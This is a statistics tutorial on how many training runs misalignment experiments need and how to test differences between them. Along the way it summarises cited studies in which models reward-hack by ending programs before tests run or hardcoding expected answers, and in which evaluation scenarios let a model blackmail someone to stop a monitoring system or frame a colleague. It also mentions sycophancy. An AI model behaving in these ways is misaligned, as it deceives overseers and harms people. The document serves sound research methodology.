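If the evidence supports two groups, the report should give the share of runs affected and the average misalignment rate in each group, along with the rate for every run. In the invented example, six of ten runs were affected, with an average misalignment rate of 80 percent, and the other four averaged 9 percent. The share needs its own margin of error, which is wide with only ten runs.

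### Why five to ten runs are rarely enough

The answer is clear for the invented runs because the groups are tight and far apart. Real runs are usually messier, and even runs from a single group leave gaps. If runs are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the largest gap between neighbors averages 52 percent of the distance from the lowest run to the highest with five runs, and 31 percent with ten. Less than 5 percent of the time, the largest gap covers at least 77 percent of that distance with five runs, or 48 percent with ten.

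None of Sahu and Pandey's five runs on the filter task fell between 24 and 76 percent, a gap that covers 60 percent of the distance from the lowest run to the highest. Five runs drawn at random from a uniform distribution would have a gap at least that large, relative to their range, about a quarter of the time.

Small samples may also contain too few runs from one of the groups. If 30 percent of runs fail, a sample of five has only a 44 percent chance of including at least two failures and two successes. With ten runs, the chance rises to 85 percent. A single run far from the others could belong to a small group or to the tail of a large one, and no test of the distribution's shape can distinguish these cases.

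Zhao and colleagues got their clearest results with at least 80 seeds per setting, which is feasible for small models. Africa and Mani needed 20 minutes per run for an 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 80 runs would take about 27 hours on two graphics processors, not counting evaluation.

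## Working out how many runs a claim needs

The number of runs a claim needs depends on what the researcher wants to claim, how widely runs of one recipe vary, and how much risk of error is acceptable. Eighty runs per setting is more than many claims need but too few for others. In these calculations, each run counts as one observation. The relevant standard deviation is the spread in measured misalignment rates across runs, which includes both real differences between runs and evaluation noise. It was 8.2 points in the earlier invented example, with 400 responses per run.

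### The average rate of one recipe

The 95 percent margin of error for a recipe's average rate is t × s/√R, where R is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their rates, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution. The multiplier would be 1.96 if the standard deviation were known exactly. It is larger when R is small because a few runs give only a rough estimate of how much the rate varies between runs.

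| Runs | Multiplier t | Margin of error if s is 8.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ±20.4 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±10.2 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±5.9 points |
| 20 | 2.09 | ±3.8 points |

With three runs and an average of 20 percent, the interval would be about 0 to 40 percent. Going from three runs to five halves the margin, a larger reduction than two extra runs give anywhere else in the table.

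*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) calculates its intervals this way, with five seeds per condition. Each seed determined LoRA's starting values and the order of the examples, but all five runs used the same generated dataset. The intervals therefore leave out differences between datasets, which Nief and colleagues found to be the larger source of variation in their own subliminal learning experiments.

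### A difference between two arms

Suppose two arms have R runs each and the same standard deviation σ. The difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R). A test at the 5 percent level calls the difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short about half the time. To have 80 percent power, the true gap Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

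Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/R).

Solving for the number of runs per arm gives

R ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

With a standard deviation of 8.2 points, detecting a 20-point gap takes about 3 runs per arm, a 10-point gap about 11, and a 5-point gap about 43, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed.

The formula treats σ as known, which matters most when it gives a small number of runs. With three runs per arm, a t-test requires a gap of 2.78 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96, so the power to detect a 20-point gap is only about 62 percent. A fourth run in each arm raises the power to about 82 percent. Adding one run per arm to the formula's answer usually gives a number within one run of the exact figure.

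| True gap | Formula, σ = 8.2 | t-test, σ = 8.2 | t-test, σ = 5 | t-test, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 points | 11 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 points | 43 | 44 | 17 | 7 |

Where this table gives two or three runs, it assumes that the rates follow a normal distribution, which so few runs can't test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering students, recommends at least ten seeds in practice and calls 30 comfortable.

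Small models make even the bottom row feasible. The subliminal learning replication completed about 1,094 runs in 518 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards, or 28 minutes per run including data generation and evaluation. At that rate, two arms of 12 runs would take about 11 hours on one card, and two arms of 44 would take about 42 hours. Askin and colleagues needed 20 to 75 minutes per run for training alone, so training 88 models at that rate would take between 29 and 110 hours.

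Using the same seeds in both arms and analyzing the difference within each pair can reduce the number of runs needed, but only if a seed that raises misalignment in one arm tends to raise it in the other. Krishnamachari gives the number of pairs as about 8 × (s/Δ)², where s is the standard deviation of those differences. If runs that share a seed are no more alike than other runs, s equals σ√2 and each arm needs as many runs as it would without pairing. A correlation of 0.5 between the arms would halve that number. When the arms train on different answers, their runs may soon diverge, so it is safer to assume no correlation until a pilot shows one.

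Showing that two recipes are about equally misaligned takes more runs than showing that they differ. The researcher has to choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points in either direction, and show that the whole 95 percent interval for the difference lies within it. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, because a small study would often produce one even if the gap were large. If the true difference is zero, an 80 percent chance that the interval falls within the margin requires about 21 × (σ/Δ)² runs per arm, where Δ is now the margin. With a standard deviation of 8.2 points, that is about 57 runs per arm for a 5-point margin and 15 for a 10-point margin.

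### The share of runs affected

If runs fall into affected and unaffected groups, the researcher may want to know what share of them are affected. When none of R runs is affected, a true share p would have produced that result with probability (1 − p)^R. Setting this to 5 percent gives the one-sided 95 percent upper limit,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/R).

A two-sided interval allows only 2.5 percent at each end, so its upper limit is higher.

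| Runs, none affected | One-sided upper limit | Two-sided upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 45% | 52% |
| 8 | 31% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 31% |
| 20 | 14% | 17% |
| 59 | 5% | 6% |

Three runs without misalignment are compatible with a recipe that produces it in more than half of runs. If 30 percent of runs are affected, a set of three will include no affected runs 34 percent of the time. At that rate, a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one affected run requires nine runs. The number rises to 29 if 10 percent of runs are affected, and to 59 if 5 percent are.

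Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculated such a limit in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a reinforcement learning study. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with rewards assigned by coin flip and looked for runs that improved anyway. They ran eight seeds from each of many checkpoints of the original model, and noted that zero successes in eight runs still allows a true success rate of up to 37 percent (the two-sided limit).

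The results justify this caution. Four of the eight runs from one checkpoint rose from 13.5 percent correct to between 59 and 77.5 percent, while the other four stayed below 50 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for a share of four in eight is 16 to 84 percent.

None of Mao and colleagues' 200 coin-flip runs from 25 earlier checkpoints reached 50 percent. Treating these as 200 draws from one recipe would give an upper limit of about 2 percent, but they warn that pooling checkpoints doesn't give them a common success rate. The low limit could apply at most to the average over those checkpoints, and the limit for any one of them is still 37 percent. Likewise, if a misalignment study trains three seeds on each of 20 datasets and finds no affected runs, the limit from pooling all 60 runs could apply at most to the average over the datasets, and the limit for any one dataset still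 depends on its three runs.

The one-sided limit is approximately 3/R, a formula known as the rule of three. It is slightly too high for ten runs (30 percent instead of 26) and very close for 59. Researchers also apply the rule to responses. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared an automatic classifier with human labels on 60 responses, found no errors, and gave an upper limit of about 5 percent for the error rate. The classifier had flagged half of those responses, so the limit for false alarms among flagged responses is based on 30 cases and is closer to 10 percent. Neither figure is an upper limit on the share of training runs that go wrong.

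Comparing the share of affected runs in two arms takes many runs, because each run contributes only a yes or a no. Distinguishing a recipe that affects 60 percent of runs from one that affects 26 percent takes roughly 30 to 40 runs per arm, depending on the test.

### The smallest p-value an exact test can give

A permutation test compares two arms without assuming that the results follow a bell curve. It lists every way of dividing the results into two arms of the same sizes and counts how many give a gap at least as large as the real one. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every run in one arm scores above every run in the other, swapping the two arms gives an equally large gap, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10, and the test can't reach significance at the 5 percent level with three runs per arm.

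If the runs are paired by seed, the test instead uses every combination of signs for the within-pair differences. This gives fewer combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is higher.

| Runs per arm | Smallest p, separate arms | Smallest p, paired by seed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

Nadaf trained three seeds on insecure code and three on the teaching version of the dataset. At step 180, between 1.75 and 4.25 percent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5 and 7.25 percent after the teaching version. The arms don't overlap, and their order is the opposite of that in the original study. But with only three seeds per arm, the exact test gives p = 0.10. Two more seeds per arm would lower this to 0.008 if the arms still didn't overlap. The evaluation was also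 imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 0.25 to 11.75 percent for the insecure-code run at 4.25 percent.

Mao and colleagues used paired permutation tests, which have little power with few seeds. They had four seeds per checkpoint with correct rewards. At the checkpoint where four of the eight coin-flip runs improved, all four correct-reward runs reached at least 98.5 percent, far above the coin-flip runs with the same seeds. Even so, a paired test on those four seeds can't give a p-value below 0.125.

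Testing several differences at once makes the limit more important. The simple Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With seven tests the threshold is 0.007, which five runs per arm can't reach even if the arms are completely separate. With six runs per arm, such arms can reach the corrected threshold for up to 23 tests.

A t-test has no such minimum, so a comparison of three runs against three can be significant. The extra evidence comes from assuming that the rates follow a normal distribution, which is hard to defend with six data points.

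### How little a pilot reveals about the spread

Every calculation for averages needs a standard deviation, which researchers usually estimate from a few pilot runs. The table shows how far the true standard deviation may be from the pilot estimate when rates are normally distributed. The required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation, so that number is much more uncertain than the standard deviation itself.

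| Pilot runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Same interval for the number of runs needed | Safety factor for the number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate | 0.27 to 39 times | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times | 0.36 to 8.3 times | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times | 0.47 to 3.3 times | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 times | 0.58 to 2.1 times | 1.4 |

The safety factor is the number by which a researcher should multiply the planned number of runs to be 80 percent sure of having enough. If a ten-run pilot suggests 12 runs per arm, for example, planning for about 20 would be prudent.

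Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They built several training datasets and explained the differences in accuracy between the resulting models. When they then retrained one configuration with three seeds, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gap between the best and worst seed was larger than any effect they had interpreted from single runs, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

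They then calculated how many seeds they would have needed for 90 percent power, which raises the constant in the formula from 15.7 to about 21. The result was about 11 seeds per arm for their largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, and they didn't have the resources to run either number. At 80 percent power, the formula gives 8 and 30 seeds per arm.

Even these numbers are very uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation at 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take three seeds per arm at the lower end and about 400 at the upper end. The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but they note that two scores near 76 and one near 69 could mean that most runs succeed and some fail.

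The same three runs gave very steady results on another measure. The typical length of the model's written reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words, compared with about 1,010 words before fine-tuning. A single run would have been enough to show that training shortened the reasoning. A study that measures several outcomes should calculate how many runs it needs for each outcome it wants to make claims about, and use the largest number.

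Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, showed that a five-run pilot can lead researchers to plan too few runs. In their example, detecting a gap of 0.9 standard deviations with 80 percent power in a one-sided test takes 17 runs per arm. With ordinary bad luck, the pilot would underestimate the standard deviation by 40 percent, and a researcher relying on it would plan 7 runs per arm, which gives only about 48 percent power. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, while Krishnamachari suggests about ten.

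Researchers can save runs by pooling the standard deviation across several recipes. Four recipes with three seeds each give about as much information about a shared standard deviation as nine runs of one recipe, provided that the recipes vary equally across seeds. Researchers should set the gap Δ to the smallest difference that would matter rather than the one seen in the pilot, because a pilot estimates the gap even less precisely than the standard deviation.

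### Simulating runs that fall into two groups

The formula for averages can give far too few runs if the pilot runs all come from one of two groups. In the earlier two-group example, cutting the share of affected runs from 60 to 26 percent lowered the average by 24 points. A researcher who assumed a standard deviation of 8.2 points would plan for four runs per arm, but the true standard deviations are over 30 points, which requires about 30 runs per arm. With four runs per arm, an ordinary t-test would detect the improvement about 20 percent of the time. With three runs per arm, the better recipe would have at least as many affected runs as the worse one 31 percent of the time.

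Simulation handles such cases without a special formula. The researcher chooses a plausible share of affected runs for each arm, and a typical rate and spread for affected and unaffected runs. A short program draws the planned number of runs from these distributions, adds the noise from sampling responses, applies the planned test, and repeats this 10,000 times. The power is the share of repetitions with a significant result. If it is too low, the researcher repeats the simulation with more runs. The researcher should also try less favorable shares of affected runs, since a pilot provides little information about them.

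Simulating two identical arms is just as important, because the share of significant results is then the false-positive rate. With two tight groups, half of all runs affected and five runs per arm, an ordinary t-test gives a false positive about 6 percent of the time. Welch's version, which doesn't assume that the two arms vary equally, does so about 2 percent of the time. Both rates are tolerable, but other tests can do much worse. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) simulated two-peaked results in which one arm had twice the standard deviation of the other. Tests based on ranks, such as the Mann–Whitney test, gave false positives more than 10 percent of the time at every sample size. When one arm's results were lopsided and the other's were symmetric, adding runs raised the false-positive rate.

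A researcher who already has many runs of one recipe can sample from them instead of from an invented distribution. Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one reinforcement-learning algorithm, repeatedly drew two random sets from them, and tested for a difference between the sets. Since all the runs came from the same algorithm, every significant difference was a false positive. For small sets, Welch's test produced false positives slightly more often than the nominal 5 percent, possibly because the distribution of results seemed to have two peaks.

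### Adding runs in stages

Researchers who don't know in advance how many seeds they need may train a few, test the difference, and add more if the result isn't significant. Using the usual threshold for every test raises the false positive rate, because each test is another chance to get a false positive. If the arms are truly identical, testing at the 5 percent level after each of three equal batches gives a false positive about 11 percent of the time. With five batches, the rate is about 14 percent.

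A stricter threshold at every stage keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. Each test then needs a p-value below about 0.029 with two stages, 0.022 with three or 0.016 with five. The researcher must fix the number of stages in advance. With three stages, the maximum number of runs has to be about 17 percent larger than in a single-test study to keep the same power, but large effects will often end the study early. For a 10-point gap and a standard deviation of 8.2 points, three batches of five runs per arm would be a reasonable plan. With five runs per arm, even an exact test can reach p = 0.008, which is low enough to stop the study after the first batch.

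Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, developed a permutation test for this purpose that can also compare more than two arms. In one example, they ran reinforcement-learning algorithms in batches of five runs, up to 30 per algorithm. On one simulated robot, five runs per algorithm were enough to separate two of them, SAC and PPO. A fixed plan of ten would have wasted five runs per algorithm. On a second robot, ten runs separated SAC from two other algorithms, but 30 didn't separate it from PPO. They conclude that SAC and PPO perform equally on that robot, but the test can't establish this because it may have missed a small difference.

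The method's strict guarantee for small samples applies to whole distributions, not averages. If two recipes have the same average misalignment rate but one varies much more, the test may correctly find that they differ, and a reader could wrongly conclude that one is more misaligned.

Mathieu and colleagues also counted runs in reinforcement-learning papers from a leading 2022 conference. Of 18 papers that used a popular set of simulated robots, 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten. Misalignment research is therefore not the only field where experiments use few seeds.

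### Why weak studies exaggerate

A study with too few runs will usually miss a real effect. If it finds one, the estimate is likely to be much too large, because only an exaggerated gap can reach significance. Suppose one recipe truly causes 5 points more misalignment than another and the standard deviation is 8.2 points. The table shows what significant results would look like, treating the standard deviation as known for simplicity.

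| Runs per arm | Power | Average gap among significant results | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 16 points | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 16% | 13 points | 2.6 times |
| 10 | 28% | 9 points | 1.9 times |
| 20 | 49% | 7 points | 1.4 times |
| 43 | 81% | 6 points | 1.1 times |

With five runs per arm, an observed gap has to be at least 10 points to be significant, so every significant result is at least double the true gap. With three runs per arm, about 3 percent of significant results point in the wrong direction.

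An exaggerated gap can leave the next study with too few runs. A second team that planned around the 13-point gap would use about eight runs per arm. If the true gap is 5 points, their power would be only about 20 percent, and they would probably report a failure to replicate. Teams planning a replication should assume a smaller gap than the published one, especially if the original study had few runs.

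When the true difference is zero, any significant gap is a false positive. Colas and colleagues compared a well-known algorithm with itself, using five seeds for each side, and found a significant difference in reward (p = .031), with a 95 percent interval from 259 to 1,564 points.

Calculating a study's power from its observed effect doesn't reveal this kind of error. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned (a correlation of magnitude 0.63, p = .07), and note that its statistical power was only 49.2 percent. That is roughly the power the study would have if the true correlation equaled the observed one. This calculation gives a figure near 50 percent for any result close to p = .05, so it adds almost no information beyond the p-value. If the true correlation was weaker than the observed one,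 the study's power was lower.

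## Testing a difference with the run as the unit

Planning the number of runs is of little use if the final test treats the response, rather than the run, as the unit. Such a test can show that two trained models differ, but researchers usually want to know whether the training recipes produce different results.

### Two models or two recipes

Suppose a researcher trains one model on each of two datasets and collects 400 responses from each. The first model gives 112 misaligned responses (28 percent) and the second gives 64 (16 percent). In a standard test for two proportions, the 12-point gap has a standard error of 2.9 points and p is about 0.00004. The two models almost certainly have different misalignment rates on these questions.

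The datasets may still be equally harmful. If the between-run standard deviation is 8 points, the measured gap between two runs of one recipe has a standard deviation of

√(8² + 8² + 2.9²) ≈ 11.7 points,

so a gap of 12 points or more turns up about 30 percent of the time. Treating the 800 responses as 800 independent pieces of evidence about the datasets is pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari gives the example of a simulated network that handles a million data packets in a single run. The packets give a precise picture of that run, but it is still only one run.

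If the two recipes were identical, with an average misalignment rate of 22 percent, the response-level test would find a significant difference 62 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Collecting 4,000 responses from each model would raise this false-positive rate to 87 percent, because the test would get better at detecting the difference between these two particular models. If the researcher trained five runs per arm but pooled all their responses, the rate would stay at 62 percent, because the extra runs would shrink the test's standard error and the real variation between the arms' averages by the same factor.

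The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one score, such as its misalignment rate, and compare the scores. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) shows that this needs no separate correction for evaluation noise, because the variation among the measured scores already includes it.

### A worked case with nine runs

Jose and Stastny published both kinds of analysis for their reward-hacking runs. Each run used 103 coding problems, and the prompt hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. One arm started from the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Another started from a version they had first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents approving of reward hacking. A third used the original model with a prompt saying that cheating was fine,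 a method called inoculation prompting. They report five runs for each arm starting from the original model and four for each arm starting from the document-trained one.

Each model's misalignment score is the average of ten parts. Eight come from Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model tests another in 101 scenarios and a judge rates the tested model's behavior. The other two come from scenarios repeated 100 times each. In one, the model can blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and in the other, it can frame a colleague for breaking securities law.

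In Jose and Stastny's main chart, the error bars come from resampling evaluation results pooled across runs. In Petri, a "seed" is a scenario, so the "per-seed" scores in this analysis are per scenario, not per training run. In an appendix, Jose and Stastny acknowledge that pooling runs this way can underestimate the variation between them, and they repeat the comparison with one score per run.

The four cheating runs with the documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, any four of the nine scores would be equally likely to belong to the document arm. There are

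9! / (4! × 5!) = 126

ways to choose four scores from nine. Only the real arrangement puts the four highest scores in the document arm, and none of the other 125 gives a gap as large in either direction. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest this test can give.

The arms have different numbers of runs, so swapping the highest and lowest scores between them can change the size of the gap, which would stay the same if the arms were equal. Putting the four lowest scores in the document arm gives a smaller gap than putting the four highest there whenever the middle score is below the average of all nine.

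The comparison with inoculation prompting also gave p = 0.008. Without the blackmail scenario, the two p-values rose to 0.016 and 0.024, because two and three of the 126 arrangements, respectively, produced a gap at least as large as the observed one. So the result is fairly robust to the choice of evaluation. However, another replication found no benefit from inoculation prompting.

The permutation test doesn't measure the size of the difference, and the closest runs in the two arms are only about 0.01 apart. The document-trained models also scored higher on average on all ten parts of the evaluation, but these results aren't independent, because they come from the same runs and the judge rated the eight Petri measures on the same conversations.

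A more serious limit is that all four runs in the document arm seem to start from the same document-trained model. If chance made that model unusually prone to misalignment, all four runs would inherit that tendency. The test therefore supports a claim about this model more than a claim about training on such documents in general. Training four models separately on the documents, then doing one reinforcement learning run from each, would test the general claim better.

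The arms also contain only runs that learned to cheat, so the test says nothing about how often each recipe leads to cheating.

### Runs that share a base model

Africa and Mani had far more runs, but many share a base model or an earlier training stage. They started with models that had one of four problems: emergent misalignment, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) or reliance on a misleading pattern in the data. They then retrained these models with seven methods that reward consistent answers, which gave 28 combinations of problem and method, with 20 to 27 runs each.

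For each combination, they counted the runs that became less misaligned and applied a sign test. If a method had no effect, each run would be equally likely to improve or get worse. They used only the direction of each change because the sizes varied so much. For example, one method reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

A method that works on the model's internal activity reduced emergent misalignment in 19 of 20 runs. The probability of a result at least that lopsided from 20 coin tosses is

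2 × (1 + 20) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

These 20 runs are apparently five seeds on each of four base models. Separate seeds can count as separate coin tosses if the claim is only about those four models. For a claim about language models in general, runs on the same base model may tend to change in the same direction. If they always did, the 20 runs would amount to four coin tosses, and even improvement on all four models would give p = 0.125.

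Base models did respond differently in these experiments. Averaged over five methods, retraining raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it by 0.2 points in its instruction-tuned version.

Pooling the methods adds another kind of dependence between runs. Across all seven methods, 115 of 160 runs became less emergently misaligned, which gives a p-value of about 0.00000003 if we treat the runs as independent. But the runs came from at most 27 misaligned models. Africa and Mani retrained each model with up to seven methods and measured all of its changes from the same starting score. If that score was too high by chance, every change would look more like an improvement. If all runs from the same misaligned model changed in the same direction, the design effect would be about 6 and the p-value about 0.02. The true p-value is probably between these two, so the pooled result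 holds up for these base models.

All ten runs at 70 billion parameters reduced emergent misalignment, but this evidence is much weaker than it looks because the runs started from only two misaligned models, each retrained with five methods. Africa and Mani call their findings at this size exploratory.

Judging whether consistency itself helps also requires comparing the runs with a control rather than with a coin toss. The researchers retrained models on their own answers without selecting for consistency. Emergent misalignment fell in 16 of 20 of these control runs (80 percent), compared with 72 percent of the runs with consistency methods. The control covered only four base models, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they support the researchers' conclusion that training on the model's own answers caused most of the improvement.

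### When the prompt is the right unit

Nadaf uses the prompt as the unit, which tests whether the same trained models would give similar results on other prompts. This is a sensible choice when no training run is involved. For example, Nadaf calculated how much the first training step would shift an untrained copy of the model toward misaligned answers. On 69 percent of 75 prompts, the shift was larger for insecure code than for the same code presented as teaching material. The model was fixed, so variation between training runs could not affect the comparison.

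The choice of unit also changed the outcome of another test. Nadaf limited which parts of the weights fine-tuning could change and tested whether this reduced the model's shift toward misaligned answers. Counting every test item separately gave p = 0.033. Grouping items that shared a prompt gave p = 0.052, even though the estimated effect was larger. Neither p-value shows whether another fine-tuning run would produce the same result.

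Seed variance is less of a problem for large effects. When Nadaf blocked a particular pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random pattern left it at 27.5 percent. Variation between seeds is a much less plausible explanation for that gap than for a shift of a few points.

A claim about new runs and new prompts has to account for variation in both. Knopov and Shvai point out that if one recipe happens to do especially well on a particular test set, adding runs will not reveal it, because every run is evaluated on that same set.

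### One dataset, several analyses

To compare the methods, suppose the researcher from the first example trains five runs per arm and collects 400 responses from each. The misalignment rates are 18, 24, 27, 33 and 38 percent in one arm and 8, 12, 15, 20 and 25 percent in the other. The averages are again 28 and 16 percent.

| Analysis | One observation is | 95% interval for the 12-point gap | p-value |
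|---|---|---|---|
| Test on pooled responses | a response | 9.5 to 14.5 points | below 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Welch's t-test | a run | 1.4 to 22.6 points | 0.03 |
| Exact permutation test | a run | not calculated | 0.048 |
| Bootstrap over runs | a run | about 4 to 20 points | not calculated |
| Paired t-test, unrelated pairs | a pair of runs | −0.7 to 24.7 points | 0.06 |

Welch's t-test is a good default for run averages that don't fall into separate groups, and it also gives a confidence interval for the difference. In the permutation test, 12 of the 252 possible arrangements give a gap of at least 12 points. Reporting both tests shows whether the conclusion depends on the t-test's assumptions.

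A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, with replacement. It should draw whole runs first, and may then draw responses within each one. If all runs are tested on the same questions and the claim extends to new questions, the bootstrap should also draw one set of questions for each new sample and use it for all the runs in that sample.

Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. If run averages follow a normal distribution, a nominal 95 percent interval for one arm's average contains the true value only about 81 percent of the time with four runs and 85 percent with five. The run-level intervals in Jose and Stastny's appendix, which come from four or five runs each, are probably too narrow for this reason. Krishnamachari advises against bootstrap intervals of this kind with fewer than eight runs.

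*Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) resampled three seeds and eight tasks together and found an effect of 0.45, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71. The paper states that it does not rely on this interval and gives more weight to the effect being positive under every seed. That is also weak evidence, because three seeds agree in direction by chance a quarter of the time.

A multilevel model analyzes individual responses but includes a separate term for each run. For misalignment, it could take the form

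log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × arm + u(run) + v(question) + w(run, question),

where p is the probability of a misaligned response, arm is 0 or 1, and β is the difference between the arms. The term u allows some runs to be more misaligned overall, v allows some questions to produce more misalignment in every run, and w allows a run to do unusually badly on a particular question. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that navigate simulated maps, separates the same kinds of variation, with maps in place of questions.

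When every run has the same number of responses to the same questions, a multilevel model and a t-test on run averages usually lead to similar conclusions. The multilevel model is more useful when runs differ in how many coherent responses they gave, or when researchers test several checkpoints from each run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) handles repeated checkpoints with either a separate term for each run or standard errors clustered by run.

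A multilevel model can't make up for having few runs. With three runs per arm, 400 responses per run and a true between-run standard deviation of 2 points, a standard estimate of the between-run variance is zero or negative about 28 percent of the time. A model that sets the variance to zero treats the responses as independent. Researchers should check the variance estimate before trusting the p-value.

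### When pairing by seed helps

In the example above, suppose the lowest run in one arm shares a seed with the lowest run in the other, and so on up to the highest. The differences within pairs are 10, 12, 12, 13 and 13 points, and the 95 percent interval shrinks to 10.5–13.5 points. The last row of the table uses the same ten rates but pairs them so that the arms are almost uncorrelated. The paired test then does slightly worse than Welch's test because it uses only five differences.

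Researchers need to decide on pairing before they see the results. Otherwise they could choose whichever test gave the smaller p-value. They also need to check that the seed fixes the same things in both arms. Krishnamachari warns that two programs with the same seed can use random numbers in a different order, so that they soon stop using the same numbers for the same steps. For example, two datasets of different sizes will generally get unrelated shuffles from the same seed. It is safer to create the starting LoRA weights and the prompt order once, save them and load them in both arms.

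Pairing is best justified when both measurements come from the same trained model, such as its misalignment rate before and after further training. Reusing seed numbers across conditions does not add independent runs of any one recipe, as *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) notes for networks of different widths.

### Correcting for many tests

A study with 28 tests and no real effects would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 76 percent of the time if the tests were independent. Africa and Mani used the Bonferroni correction, which set their threshold at 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. To pass, a combination with 20 runs needed at least 18 changes in the same direction, and one with 27 runs needed at least 22. Six of the 28 combinations passed. One method reduced emergent misalignment in 21 of 27 runs, one too few to pass.

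Holm's method also limits the chance of any false positive to 5 percent, but it is sometimes less strict than Bonferroni and never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and it stops at the first failure. Of the four p-values from Jose and Stastny (0.008, 0.008, 0.016 and 0.024), only the first two pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125, while all four pass under Holm's method.

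The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant, which suits a broad search for effects to test again. Of Africa and Mani's 28 p-values, the same six are significant under Holm's method as under Bonferroni, and twelve are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. None of these corrections fixes p-values computed with the wrong unit of analysis, because each assumes the original p-values are valid.

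Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together for multiple comparisons. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the study with coin-flip rewards, applies Holm's method separately within seven groups of tests and also reports a correction across all 290, so readers can see which findings depend on the grouping. With few runs, it is better to choose one or two main comparisons in advance and describe the rest as exploratory. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment* did this in one evaluation, correcting for two planned comparisons and treating all others as descriptive.

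### What to report

A chart should show every run as its own point, as in Jose and Stastny's appendix. The reader can then spot a single extreme run or two distinct groups of runs. If the claim is about a difference, the report should also give an interval for that difference, because the two arms' error bars can overlap even when the difference is significant.

Plotting each seed's result also shows disagreements that a single pooled p-value can hide. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own answers, a model trained with one method solved 20 new problems under the first seed and failed 11 it had previously solved. Under the other two seeds, it lost more problems than it gained (29 lost and 19 gained, then 24 lost and 18 gained). The study reports this range without a pooled p-value. It compares all three seeds on the same 175 problems because the first run was originally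 evaluated on a longer test.

An experiment's report should include its failed runs. Krishnamachari recommends writing down before training begins which reasons would justify excluding a run, never excluding one because of its result, and giving the conclusion with and without the excluded runs if they matter. It is reasonable to exclude a run that crashed because of a hardware fault, but a run that doesn't become misaligned is a result and should stay in.

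Researchers should fix the seeds and the number of runs in advance, so that they can't keep adding runs until they get the result they want. *Memory or a Clock?* recorded three pilot seeds and a rule for generating 27 more in a plan file before any run started.

The report should name the unit of analysis and give the number of units at each level, including base models, generated datasets and earlier training stages. Africa and Mani give a total of 602 runs, but the runs in their four pooled tests add up to 682, apparently because the total counts 80 runs for two methods together while the tests count 80 for each. A table with one row per run would have resolved the discrepancy.

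A clear statement of the invented comparison would be "We trained five runs per dataset on one base model and excluded none. Average misalignment was 28 percent with the first dataset and 16 percent with the second, a difference of 12 points (95 percent interval 1 to 23, Welch's t-test on run averages, p = 0.03)."

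## Reading a result that rests on one run of a large model

Researchers who work with large models often can't afford five runs per dataset. Africa and Mani, for example, had only one seed per recipe at 70 billion parameters. Training for consistency usually reduced reward hacking in their smaller models but increased it at 70 billion parameters. The reversal may be due to the larger size or to an unusual seed, and one run per recipe isn't enough to tell which.

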